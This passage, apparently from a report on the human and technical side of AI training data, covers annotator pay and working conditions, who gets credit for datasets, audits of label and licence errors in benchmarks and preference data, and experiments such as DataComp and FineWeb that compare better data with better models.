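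The owners of data companies have done far better. In July, Nieva (2026) estimated in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that each of Mercor's three founders, all aged 23, would be worth $4.3 billion if investors agreed to value the company at $20 billion. The claim that data work is poorly rewarded therefore holds for only some people in the data business.

### Working conditions in the American study

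Between April and July 2025, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers. Their jobs included rating search results, writing model answers, testing chatbots for harmful output and moderating content, so the study covers evaluation as well as training.

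The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour would bring in $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Somebody with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns less than $12 for each hour at the desk.

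More than half of the respondents (53%) also took unpaid tests to qualify for projects. Suppliers can suspend workers, often automatically, for missing a target. This had happened to 31% of the respondents, most of whom earned nothing while suspended. One former worker for Outlier, an annotation platform, lost access for three months and got it back only when a manager intervened.

The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with grievances were more likely to see it and to answer it, and the union was campaigning over pay at GlobalLogic, one of the main employers in the sample. As with the 2020 interviews, the sample isn't random, so the percentages don't describe the whole workforce.

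Some of the figures rest on much smaller groups. The median wage comes from 137 answers, after the researchers removed two very high ones, which probably changed the median little. The median of about $21 for independent contractors comes from only 21 people. Of the 22 people who had ever worked out their effective hourly pay, 73% believed they had at times earned less than the minimum wage.

Respondents in the study did value working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported a disability. Several wanted to keep their jobs, but on better terms. Google's search raters had won a pay rise in 2023 with the union's support, from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

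Accounts from elsewhere describe similar insecurity. Katya, the pseudonym of a former journalist in the 凤凰网 feature, had to install monitoring software before starting with Mercor. Managers called the company whose model she was training only "the client". The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later said it had been cancelled. She was saving for the deposit on a flat at the time. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call due 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Yang found that companies in China often pay only after they have approved the finished work, so people can spend hours on tasks and receive nothing.

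### Who receives the credit

Credit for a dataset paper goes to its authors, who seldom label the data. ImageNet's 2009 paper had six authors, while about 50,000 people checked the pictures. One of Yang's interviewees complained that annotators do the manual work so that others "get the credit for the intelligence". Giving dataset papers more prestige at conferences would not address this complaint and could widen the gap between authors and annotators.

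A worker in the American study pointed out that confidentiality agreements prevent people from describing their projects in detail, "which hurts resumes". Many annotators don't know which model they helped to train, so they couldn't claim credit even if employers wanted to give it.

There are reasons for the present convention. Authors answer for a paper's claims, and somebody who labelled 200 pictures under fixed instructions can't answer for the dataset's design. Many annotators also want anonymity, and some would surely prefer a higher wage to a line in the acknowledgements. The argument for sharing credit is stronger when annotators supply the judgement that makes a dataset useful.

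Tattle, the Indian group that builds datasets for online safety, is one example. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* describes how 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote Hindi prompts to test whether chatbots respond safely to hate and to questions about sex crimes. They worked in small groups over six 90-minute workshops and chose one of the two topics themselves. For another dataset, a list of more than 650 abusive terms, contributors recorded how severe each term is, whether people use it casually and what makes it offensive. These notes make the list much more informative than the bare list of rude words that Google's team applied to C4.

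Because contributors have this much influence, Tattle has had to consider more than how to name them. It has also had to consider whose views should settle disputes about the dataset, what rights people keep over the material they contributed, and how far the organisation is only a custodian of the data. These questions rarely come up when a company treats annotators as interchangeable, because the company has already settled them all in its own favour.

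### Whether better pay and instructions improve labels

There is an economic argument for treating annotators better, as well as one based on fairness. Laux et al. (2025) argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* that higher pay and clearer instructions can produce more accurate labels, and therefore better AI systems, so developers have a financial reason to invest in both. They contrast two kinds of instruction, rules and standards. A rule tells the annotator what to do in a specified case, such as "mark any post that contains one of these words". A standard states a principle for the annotator to apply, such as "mark posts that demean a group". Rules make answers more consistent but fail on cases their writers didn't foresee, while standards cover more cases but require more skill.

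A simple calculation shows how much accuracy can be worth. Suppose annotators label each item correctly 80% of the time, with two possible labels, and make their mistakes independently. If three of them vote on every item, the majority is right with probability

$$3(0.8)^2(0.2) + (0.8)^3 = 0.896$$

If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. One annotator who is right 90% of the time does slightly better, so a buyer could pay that person almost three times as much per label and still spend less. Clarifying confusing instructions helps even more, because annotators who misread the same sentence make the same mistake, and voting doesn't remove it.

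The American study suggests that instructions could be much better. Only 14% of respondents said that the measures employers used to judge them were completely clear. A fifth said that several times a day they received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and another 26% said this happened several times a week. The study's headline figure of 87% includes everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. One fact-checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that they caused 75% of poor or unusable work. The revisions would have wasted both paid and unpaid hours.

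Deadlines also make accurate work harder. Of the 69% of respondents whose employers set an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater for the supplier Telus described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. It makes no financial sense for the worker to watch the whole video on those terms, although the client presumably wants to know what is in it.

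Even if better working conditions pay for themselves overall, one obstacle to introducing them is that the savings and the costs fall on different firms. A supplier competing for a contract gains from a low price and a fast turnaround, while the AI developer bears the cost of bad labels, often without discovering where they came from. Yang found that companies want to keep experienced annotators because new ones need training and work slowly. But many leave over the poor pay, and some companies have responded by recruiting disabled people through local-government schemes, because disabled workers are less able to quit.

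Buyers may be getting better at detecting bad data. 硅星人 reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and to run ablations, comparing models trained with and without a batch of data. Some found that the data was a mess and blacklisted the supplier. This gives suppliers a reason to care about accuracy, though they could respond by dismissing annotators faster rather than paying or instructing them better.

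Higher pay alone may not be enough. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that data collection systems prioritise speed, scale and efficiency at the expense of contributors' interest in the task for its own sake, so people lose interest and the data gets worse. They want these systems to draw on what contributors already care about instead of relying only on external rewards. Tattle's workshops fit this approach, since the contributors had experience of the harms they were documenting and wanted to reduce them.

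The two arguments are compatible, because Santy and colleagues object to relying on payment alone and do not defend low pay. With a fixed budget, however, a company following Laux and colleagues would raise rates and rewrite the guidelines, while one following Santy and colleagues would redesign the task so that people want to do it well. Motivating annotators this way seems more promising for a dataset about abuse than for drawing boxes around vending machines. Both works argue for a policy, and a fair test would randomly assign similar annotators to different rates, instructions and task designs, then compare their labels with those of an expert panel.

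### How far AI has taken over data work

Santy and colleagues also warn that chatbots threaten the quality of data that is supposed to come from people. An annotator with a strict time limit can ask a chatbot for the answer, so the buyer pays for human judgement but gets a model's output. Managers sometimes encourage this. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for GlobalLogic, said workers were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, instead of researching it. If Gemini is wrong, its error can end up in the data meant to correct the model.

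Developers also openly use models for the same steps. A model given written instructions can label a picture, score a web page for quality or write an answer to train another model. People may then check only a sample, or only the items on which several models disagree. Jia and colleagues note that developers already train models on a mix of human and synthetic material, but the proportions are usually as secret as the rest of the data. 硅星人 reports claims that some suppliers get experts to vouch for synthetic data, so even a buyer may not know how much of a dataset people wrote.

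Data suppliers also use AI heavily. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries, according to TrustList. "Salaries" presumably covers only its own employees, because it spends far more than that on contractors. Annotators see this change in their daily tasks. One worker in the American study had rated AI responses to tasks about rating AI, and Yang's interviewees often couldn't tell whether a person or a program had assessed their work.

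All ten of Yang's interviewees said that they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. In the American survey, 52% believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% that they were training it to replace their own. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer on Google projects at the consultancy Accenture, said that managers were cutting the style guide from 400 rules to about 200 because the AI tools couldn't check them all. She said that the writers seemed to spend a quarter of the day dealing with complaints about errors, many of which the tools had introduced.

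Demand for specialists has grown over the same period, as Mercor's revenue shows. Models now handle much of the routine labelling, and developers want help with work that models still do badly or that no program can check. Practice environments may reduce this demand too, because a verifier can score millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, and in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments. But people still have to write the tasks and decide what counts as success, and a mistake in a verifier affects every attempt it scores.

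Mercor's forecasts imply that its contractors will be paid more in total but receive a smaller share of its revenue. It expected annualised revenue to rise from $2 billion in June 2026 to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to grow from 33% to 46% in 2027. If those costs are mostly pay, contractors' total pay would rise from about $1.3 billion a year to about $1.5 billion, though little of the increase is likely to go to people who do basic labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars.

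## What audits of datasets find

Companies keep most of their training data private, so nearly all audits concern public datasets, where other people can usually repeat the check.

### Wrong labels in famous test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Having people check every label would have cost too much, so they used a model to flag suspicious ones. Five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged item and said whether it matched the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For the largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported the given label.

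"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (2021) reports an audit of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that were likely to be wrong, and crowdworkers who reviewed them confirmed 51% of the suspected errors on average. Estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. The audit found 2,916 errors, or about 6%, in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing because the test labels are not public.

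### How confident learning works

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the search method of the same name. It requires only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities.

The probabilities must come from a model that never trained on the item in question, because a model that has fitted a wrong label predicts that label confidently. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that scores based on such a model's confidence make the training set look clean. The usual method is to split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

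Next, each class gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ across the items labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}(j;x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of those items. Suppose people have labelled ten photographs, five as cats and five as dogs.

| Photo | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
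| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| 9 | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |
| 10 | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |

The threshold for cats is 0.72, the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10, and the threshold for dogs is 0.65. A photograph counts as a cat or a dog if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. With more classes, an item can pass several thresholds, and it then counts as the most probable of those classes. Photo 9 reaches neither threshold, but a cruder method that always used the model's most probable class would have labelled it a mislabelled cat.

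The counts then have to match the number of labels. Of the four photographs labelled "dog" that passed a threshold, one looks like a cat. Applying that quarter to all five gives 1.25 errors. With the one error among the cats, the estimate is

$$\frac{1 + 1.25}{10} = 22.5\%$$

That is about two errors in ten photographs. The auditors rank the photographs by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the most likely alternative, and send the top two to human checkers. Photo 5 ranks first, with a gap of 0.80, and photo 10 second, with a gap of 0.60.

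The method assumes that the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the method treats every leopard photograph as equally likely to be mislabelled. In practice, blurred photographs are mislabelled more often than clear ones.

The method Northcutt's team used to flag label errors also misses some. In the ImageNet audit, experts who spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the crowd workers, found something wrong with 16% of the images the method had not flagged. The team concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than 6%. Much of that gap comes from their definition of an error, which included images where both the label and the model's suggestion were correct. Without those images, the experts' percentages imply an error rate of roughly 9%.

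### Whether the errors change the rankings

Correcting the test labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But the order nearly reversed when the models were scored against the corrected labels on only the mislabelled images. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if correctable errors made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

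The reversal is probably exaggerated. The researchers used ResNet-50 to find suspicious images, so the subset consists of images whose wrong label ResNet-50 had given a low probability. This selection favours models that behave like ResNet-50.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough relabelling, in which seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The new labels raised the score of EVA-02, the best of ten models, by only 0.05 points, but GPT-5.4's by 5.1. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's labels, while GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, so the old labels exaggerated the gap between them.

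The top two and bottom three of the ten models kept their places, but EfficientNetV2 dropped from third to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP2, a model trained on images paired with text. The new scoring accepts any correct label when a picture has several, but the SigLIP2 models were also ahead on pictures with only one label, so lenient scoring doesn't fully explain the change. Someone using the old ranking to choose between these models could have picked the wrong one.

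Label errors are much more common in benchmarks made deliberately hard. When models do too well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. But some of those answers are marked wrong only because the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and found that 61% of the images that all of them missed were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers, even after 2,280 images with debatable labels had been removed.

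Even there, the rankings mostly held. With strict scoring against the corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved more than two places, and the best model's accuracy rose by one point. But Guo found that models trained on images and text, which had seemed to do 3.7 points worse on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet scores predicted, did 2.1 points better than predicted after correction. However, AI judges supplied some of those corrections, and on the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the models still did worse than predicted.

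*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of scanned documents that came out of litigation. About 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The documents also carry identification codes added during the litigation, and a classifier that sees only these codes is 69% accurate. Each defect the auditors measured changed accuracy by several points, while successive versions of a leading model differ by less than one point, so their scores don't show which version understands documents better.

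A system that scores 98.8% on this benchmark disagrees with the official label on only 1.2% of documents. If the test set's error rate matches the overall rate, the system must be reproducing nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

### Answer keys for language models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in the answer keys of seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. They used a statistical method from exam design, where stronger candidates should be more likely to give the official answer, and the answer key is probably wrong if they are less likely to give it. Using responses from 114 models, Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each item and ranked the items by how much better the second pattern fitted. GPT-5.4, rather than a person, then checked the 200 most suspicious items using several models' assessments, and classified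 95% as mislabelled.

In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer officially labeled "better" states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many errors came from automatic rules, such as marking a response correct because it met a length limit. The builders copied other errors from older benchmarks. Some items had no single best answer.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores answers, ranks high on one of these benchmarks, but part of its score seems to come from repeating these errors. It matched the official answer on 78% of the mislabelled items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

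### Missing and wrong licences

For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced 1,858 text datasets used to refine language models. They gathered every licence claim they could find, searched for terms that each dataset's creators had attached to it, and sorted the results by what people may do with the data. Jia and colleagues cite this audit's figures on licence errors.

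Between 69% and 72% of the datasets on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, the main websites for sharing datasets, had no stated licence. After the search for licences, only 30% still had none. The licence listed was too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

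Those last percentages are easy to misread because they include blank entries for datasets whose authors had restricted commercial use. By the auditors' own counts, about 15% of all entries on Hugging Face gave an explicit licence more permissive than the one the auditors found. A cautious company might avoid a dataset with a blank entry but unknowingly break the terms of one wrongly labelled as allowing commercial use.

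An error in a dataset's licence can change what a company can train on, though it can't change a ranking of models. The datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task, twice as many as the commercially usable ones.

Between 50% and 80% of datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those released in 2023. However, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases when they built a model into an application. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's standard fields, so it is hard to begin checking licence terms for the rest. Only 2.3% of datasets included the full licence text and required notices, compared with 74.2% of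 applications on GitHub, where software developers have had much longer to form the habit.

### Web text

Nobody can read all of a large web corpus, so auditors sample or search it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that hardware limits restricted one 2021 audit to 1% of the files in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Studies of Common Crawl have found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%, even after conventional filtering.

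The best-known audit of C4, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) summarises it, found a disproportionate loss of minority-related text, as well as unexpected sources and text from benchmarks. Another audit found text with the wrong language label in multilingual collections. A developer relying on these labels could think that a model had ample training in a language that barely appeared in its data.

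Newer collections are cleaner in some respects. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent's audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, in which a native speaker judged documents. The audit found whole groups of pages that were adult spam, but the dataset's builders had removed nearly all email addresses. Of the sampled documents, 3.74% contained a placeholder for deleted personal data, and only 0.009% contained an address the builders had missed.

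Benchmark text in a training corpus could invalidate results if a model has memorised the answers, but it did not change the conclusion of *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026). The researchers found 163 test items that shared a run of 13 words with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and scored their models again without them. The advantage they were measuring rose from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points in the larger model and from 2.86 to 2.88 in the smaller. In the benchmarks with the most overlap, the shared text was mostly background passages, not answers. Memorised answers could still matter a great deal in other cases.

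### Human preference data

To make a chatbot helpful and safe, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

HH-RLHF, released by Anthropic, is a widely used dataset of such choices. Estimates of its error rate vary greatly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, software that implements confident learning, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for choices that conflicted with similar comparisons elsewhere in the data. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the pairs it examined, which exposed 3,873 flawed records, a small share of the dataset.

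The 39% figure covers suspected errors, and workers in the test-set audit confirmed only about half of the errors suspected there. Confident learning also suits this data poorly because the risk of an "error" varies from item to item, contrary to the method's assumption. People disagree most about ambiguous questions and closely matched answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that there is often no true label to recover. One person may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one without either being mistaken.

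Inconsistency in ratings can be detected even when there is no true answer to check them against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two other datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that typical annotators routinely gave inconsistent ratings to similar prompts, so dismissing a few careless annotators would not solve the problem.

Some of the suspect labels seem to make models worse. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF choices that a model disagreed with and trained a chatbot on the result. That chatbot improved more than one trained on the original choices, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled.

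### Why random errors do less damage

Models can learn surprisingly well from bad labels if the errors are random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed a random share of the choices in four preference datasets. The performance of reward models of various sizes hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the choices were reversed.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a share $r$ of the labels are reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

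$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 80% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are reversed, 62% still favour A. A keeps its majority until half the labels are reversed, so with enough examples, a model can still learn which answer people prefer.

Systematic errors don't cancel this way. Suppose the same number of wrong labels all fell on medical questions, where hurried annotators chose the more confident answer over the correct one. Nearly every label on those questions would be wrong, even though the overall error rate would be the same.

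Errors in real datasets tend to follow patterns. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) audits Pascal VOC, in which annotators were supposed to draw a box around every object. The audit found 1,835 missing boxes in the training images but only 29 objects with the wrong class. The unboxed objects were often small, so a model trained on these images could learn to treat small objects as background. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions distort people's choices during a session, which would push many labels in the same direction. It proposes a way to look for the effect but does not establish how large it is.

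Language benchmarks have had a related fault. Paullada and colleagues cite experiments in which models did well at reading comprehension and similar tasks after training on inputs so incomplete that a person could only have guessed. The models were exploiting patterns in how annotators had written the items. Even if all the official answers were correct, the scores would not measure comprehension, which is mainly what people took them to show.

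In test data, random errors mostly lower every good model's score by a similar amount, which is why so many rankings stay the same after the errors are corrected. These errors matter more when the leading models are less than a point apart. Land and Bikel note that an ambiguous item that is harmless in training is a poor test question, because the benchmark treats its label as the truth.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

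Errors like these would result if the field didn't reward careful data work, but they would also result from a small budget, a deadline or honest disagreement. The wrong labels look the same in each case, so the error rates don't prove that weak incentives are the cause.

The time required could by itself explain much of why large datasets go unchecked. At 67 seconds an image, one expert would need about 13 years of full-time work to check the 1.4 million images in the ImageNet contest. Even then the result would not be final, since the experts in the 2021 audit initially disagreed on 23% of the images they reviewed.

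Careful annotation doesn't eliminate errors either. Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators, answered questions as they arose and reviewed the work continually, but still had to rewrite the guidelines repeatedly and start a second round of checking. In an earlier test on difficult images, the annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with theirs.

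None of these audits compared datasets built for similar tasks, with similar budgets, by teams that stood to gain different amounts from accuracy, so they can't isolate the effect of incentives. Auditors also tend to choose datasets that are famous or already under suspicion, so their figures don't give an error rate for datasets in general.

Responses to an audit are somewhat better evidence about priorities than its findings. The maintainers of ImageNet and Tiny Images acted on complaints about offensive categories, but wrong labels have drawn a weaker response. Researchers have published corrected ImageNet labels several times since 2020, yet most papers still report scores on the original 2012 labels. The corrections are free to download, so cost can't explain this. The wish to compare new results with old ones could explain it, even in a field that valued data work.

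## Experiments that compare better data with better models

An audit can count a dataset's errors, but it can't show whether correcting them would be a better use of time than working on the model. The shortfall claim depends on that comparison, and a few groups have run experiments that come close to making it.

### What a fair comparison requires

A team can compare better data with better models by training an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new dataset, using the same amount of computation for all four combinations. Starting from the old architecture and old dataset, changing only one of them shows how much that change contributes. Changing both shows whether the two gains add up. The team also has to tune every combination equally carefully, because almost any change looks like an improvement over a badly tuned baseline.

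Differences in score are awkward to compare, since five points may be easy to gain at 40% and very hard at 90%. Researchers therefore often use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation the old method would need to match the new method's result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of the computation $C$. If $P$ is performance, the gain $f(C)$ satisfies

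$$P_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = P_{\text{old}}(C)$$

In this invented example, a team trains one architecture on two datasets:

| Units of computation | Accuracy with old data | Accuracy with new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% |
| 4 | 48% | 54% |
| 8 | 52% | 56% |
| 16 | 56% | 58% |

Reaching 48% takes four units of computation with the old data and one with the new, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Reaching 56% takes sixteen units with the old data and eight with the new, so the gain is only 2. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little without the amount of computation at which it was measured.

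The main experiments on data and models equalise computation but don't compare working hours. A fourfold gain is well worth the effort if two engineers found it in a month, but it may not be if fifty people needed a year. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of what data work yields than of whether people do too little of it.

### The steel plant

In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) argues for data-centric AI with the example of a steel plant that wanted software to recognise 39 types of defect in steel sheets. By his account, the existing system was 76% accurate and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams spent months trying other architectures and settings on the plant's data, without any improvement. Then an engineer from Ng's company, Landing AI, worked on the data and got past 90% in about two weeks. Among other things, the engineer noticed that two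 annotators drew boxes around specks of lubricant in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but mixing them made it harder for the model to learn.

This is one project, described by the head of a company that sells tools for the more successful approach. The teams may have differed in skill as well as in method. If the engineer also made the test labels consistent, some of the improvement came from those labels rather than from a better model. The lubricant problem can't explain much of the rise, because only about 30 of some 10,000 images showed that defect. Even if the plant gave all 39 defect types equal weight when averaging accuracy, a perfect score on one of them could add at most 2.6 points of the 14-point rise.

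Ng also gives a statistical reason to expect gains from consistent labels. In some cases, a model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with noisy labels and $1/m$ with consistent ones, where $m$ is the number of examples. If both constants were 1, reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 noisy examples or 100 consistent ones. Ng adds that at internet companies with a hundred million images, he could train on noisy data and let the errors average out. So the argument is strongest for factories and clinics with a few dozen examples of each problem, and it doesn't carry over to models that learn from the web.

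### DataComp

For web-scale data, the best evidence comes from contests in which everyone trains the same model. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had run thousands of experiments isolating the effects of architectures and training objectives, but often treated a dataset as a single unit. Like the earlier DataPerf, their contest fixes the model and varies the data, with up to 12.8 billion examples.

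Entrants in DataComp start from a common pool of images and captions from Common Crawl. In the main track, they choose which pairs to keep, then use the organisers' code and settings to train CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. The trained model classifies a photograph by picking the category name that fits it best, so DataComp can evaluate it on 38 tests without training it on examples from them. The organisers also fix the number of examples used in training, counting repeats, so an entrant who keeps a tenth of the pool trains on each pair about ten times.

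The most successful filter combined two rules. One used an existing CLIP model to rate how well each caption matched its image and kept the top 30%. The other kept only images similar to those in ImageNet. About 11% of the pool passed both. These are the average scores on the 38 tests, out of 100:

| Pairs in the pool | No filter | Best filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 13.2 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
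| 128 million | 25.8 | 32.8 | 7.0 |
| 1.28 billion | 43.7 | 53.7 | 10.0 |
| 12.8 billion | 62.1 | 66.3 | 4.2 |

With the largest pool, the combined filter raised accuracy on ImageNet from 72.3% to 79.2%. The same architecture, with the same computation, had reached 75.5% when trained on OpenAI's private dataset and 73.1% when trained on LAION-2B, a larger public one. These comparisons isolate the effect of the data well. Gadre and colleagues also point out that a bigger model trained on LAION-2B had needed nine times the computation to reach 78.5%. That comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much computation better data saves, because the two models differ in size.

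### DataComp-LM and the question-and-answer filter

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar contest for this stage. The pool holds 240 trillion tokens of web text, and entrants can compete at five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes about 26 hours of a high-end graphics processor's time at the smallest scale and 7,300 at the largest.

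The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. Some improvements came from very unglamorous steps. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text for each page, but extracting the text again from the original page code, with better software, raised the score in one test from 20.7 to 24.1. (The scale sets guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100.)

The largest gains came from using a model to choose pages. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. The best was a fastText classifier, a small program that classifies a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 30.2, compared with 28.6 for a method that prompted a language model to judge whether each page was helpful and 27.5 for the same text without a model-based filter. They also found that people's judgements of a page's quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

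The classifier learned from about 200,000 examples each of good and bad pages. The bad examples were random web pages. Earlier teams had taken the good ones from sources such as Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues instead tried a set of instructions with answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Keeping the 10% of pages most like these examples gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a score of 41.0. Models that differed only in the choice of good examples scored 35.7 with Wikipedia and 37.5 with the best of the conventional choices.

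The final model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation in training. Some of the final model's efficiency may have come from the training procedure, or from the code and mathematics that Li and colleagues added for this run.

Their smaller runs allow a stricter comparison. A model trained on 140 billion tokens from their filter scored slightly higher on MMLU, and on both of their average scores, than a model of the same size trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a good rival collection of educational web pages. Training on half the tokens took half the computation, so the filter's compute-equivalent gain over FineWeb-Edu was at least 2 at that scale.

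### FineWeb and the results nobody expected

FineWeb-Edu was itself a large improvement on earlier collections. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built it at Hugging Face by testing one processing step at a time (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). For each version of the data, they trained two models with the same design and number of tokens on different random samples, then averaged the scores. They trained more than 70 models in all.

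Some obvious ways to improve the data failed. Websites copy each other and Common Crawl revisits them, so the team tried removing near-duplicates across all 96 of Common Crawl's snapshots. This cut the data to 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text removed from it. The model trained on the removed text did better. The pages kept because they had no near-duplicates included a lot of advertising and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot kept 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

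To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers had Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu gave the same MMLU score as training on 300 billion tokens of the next-best public dataset.

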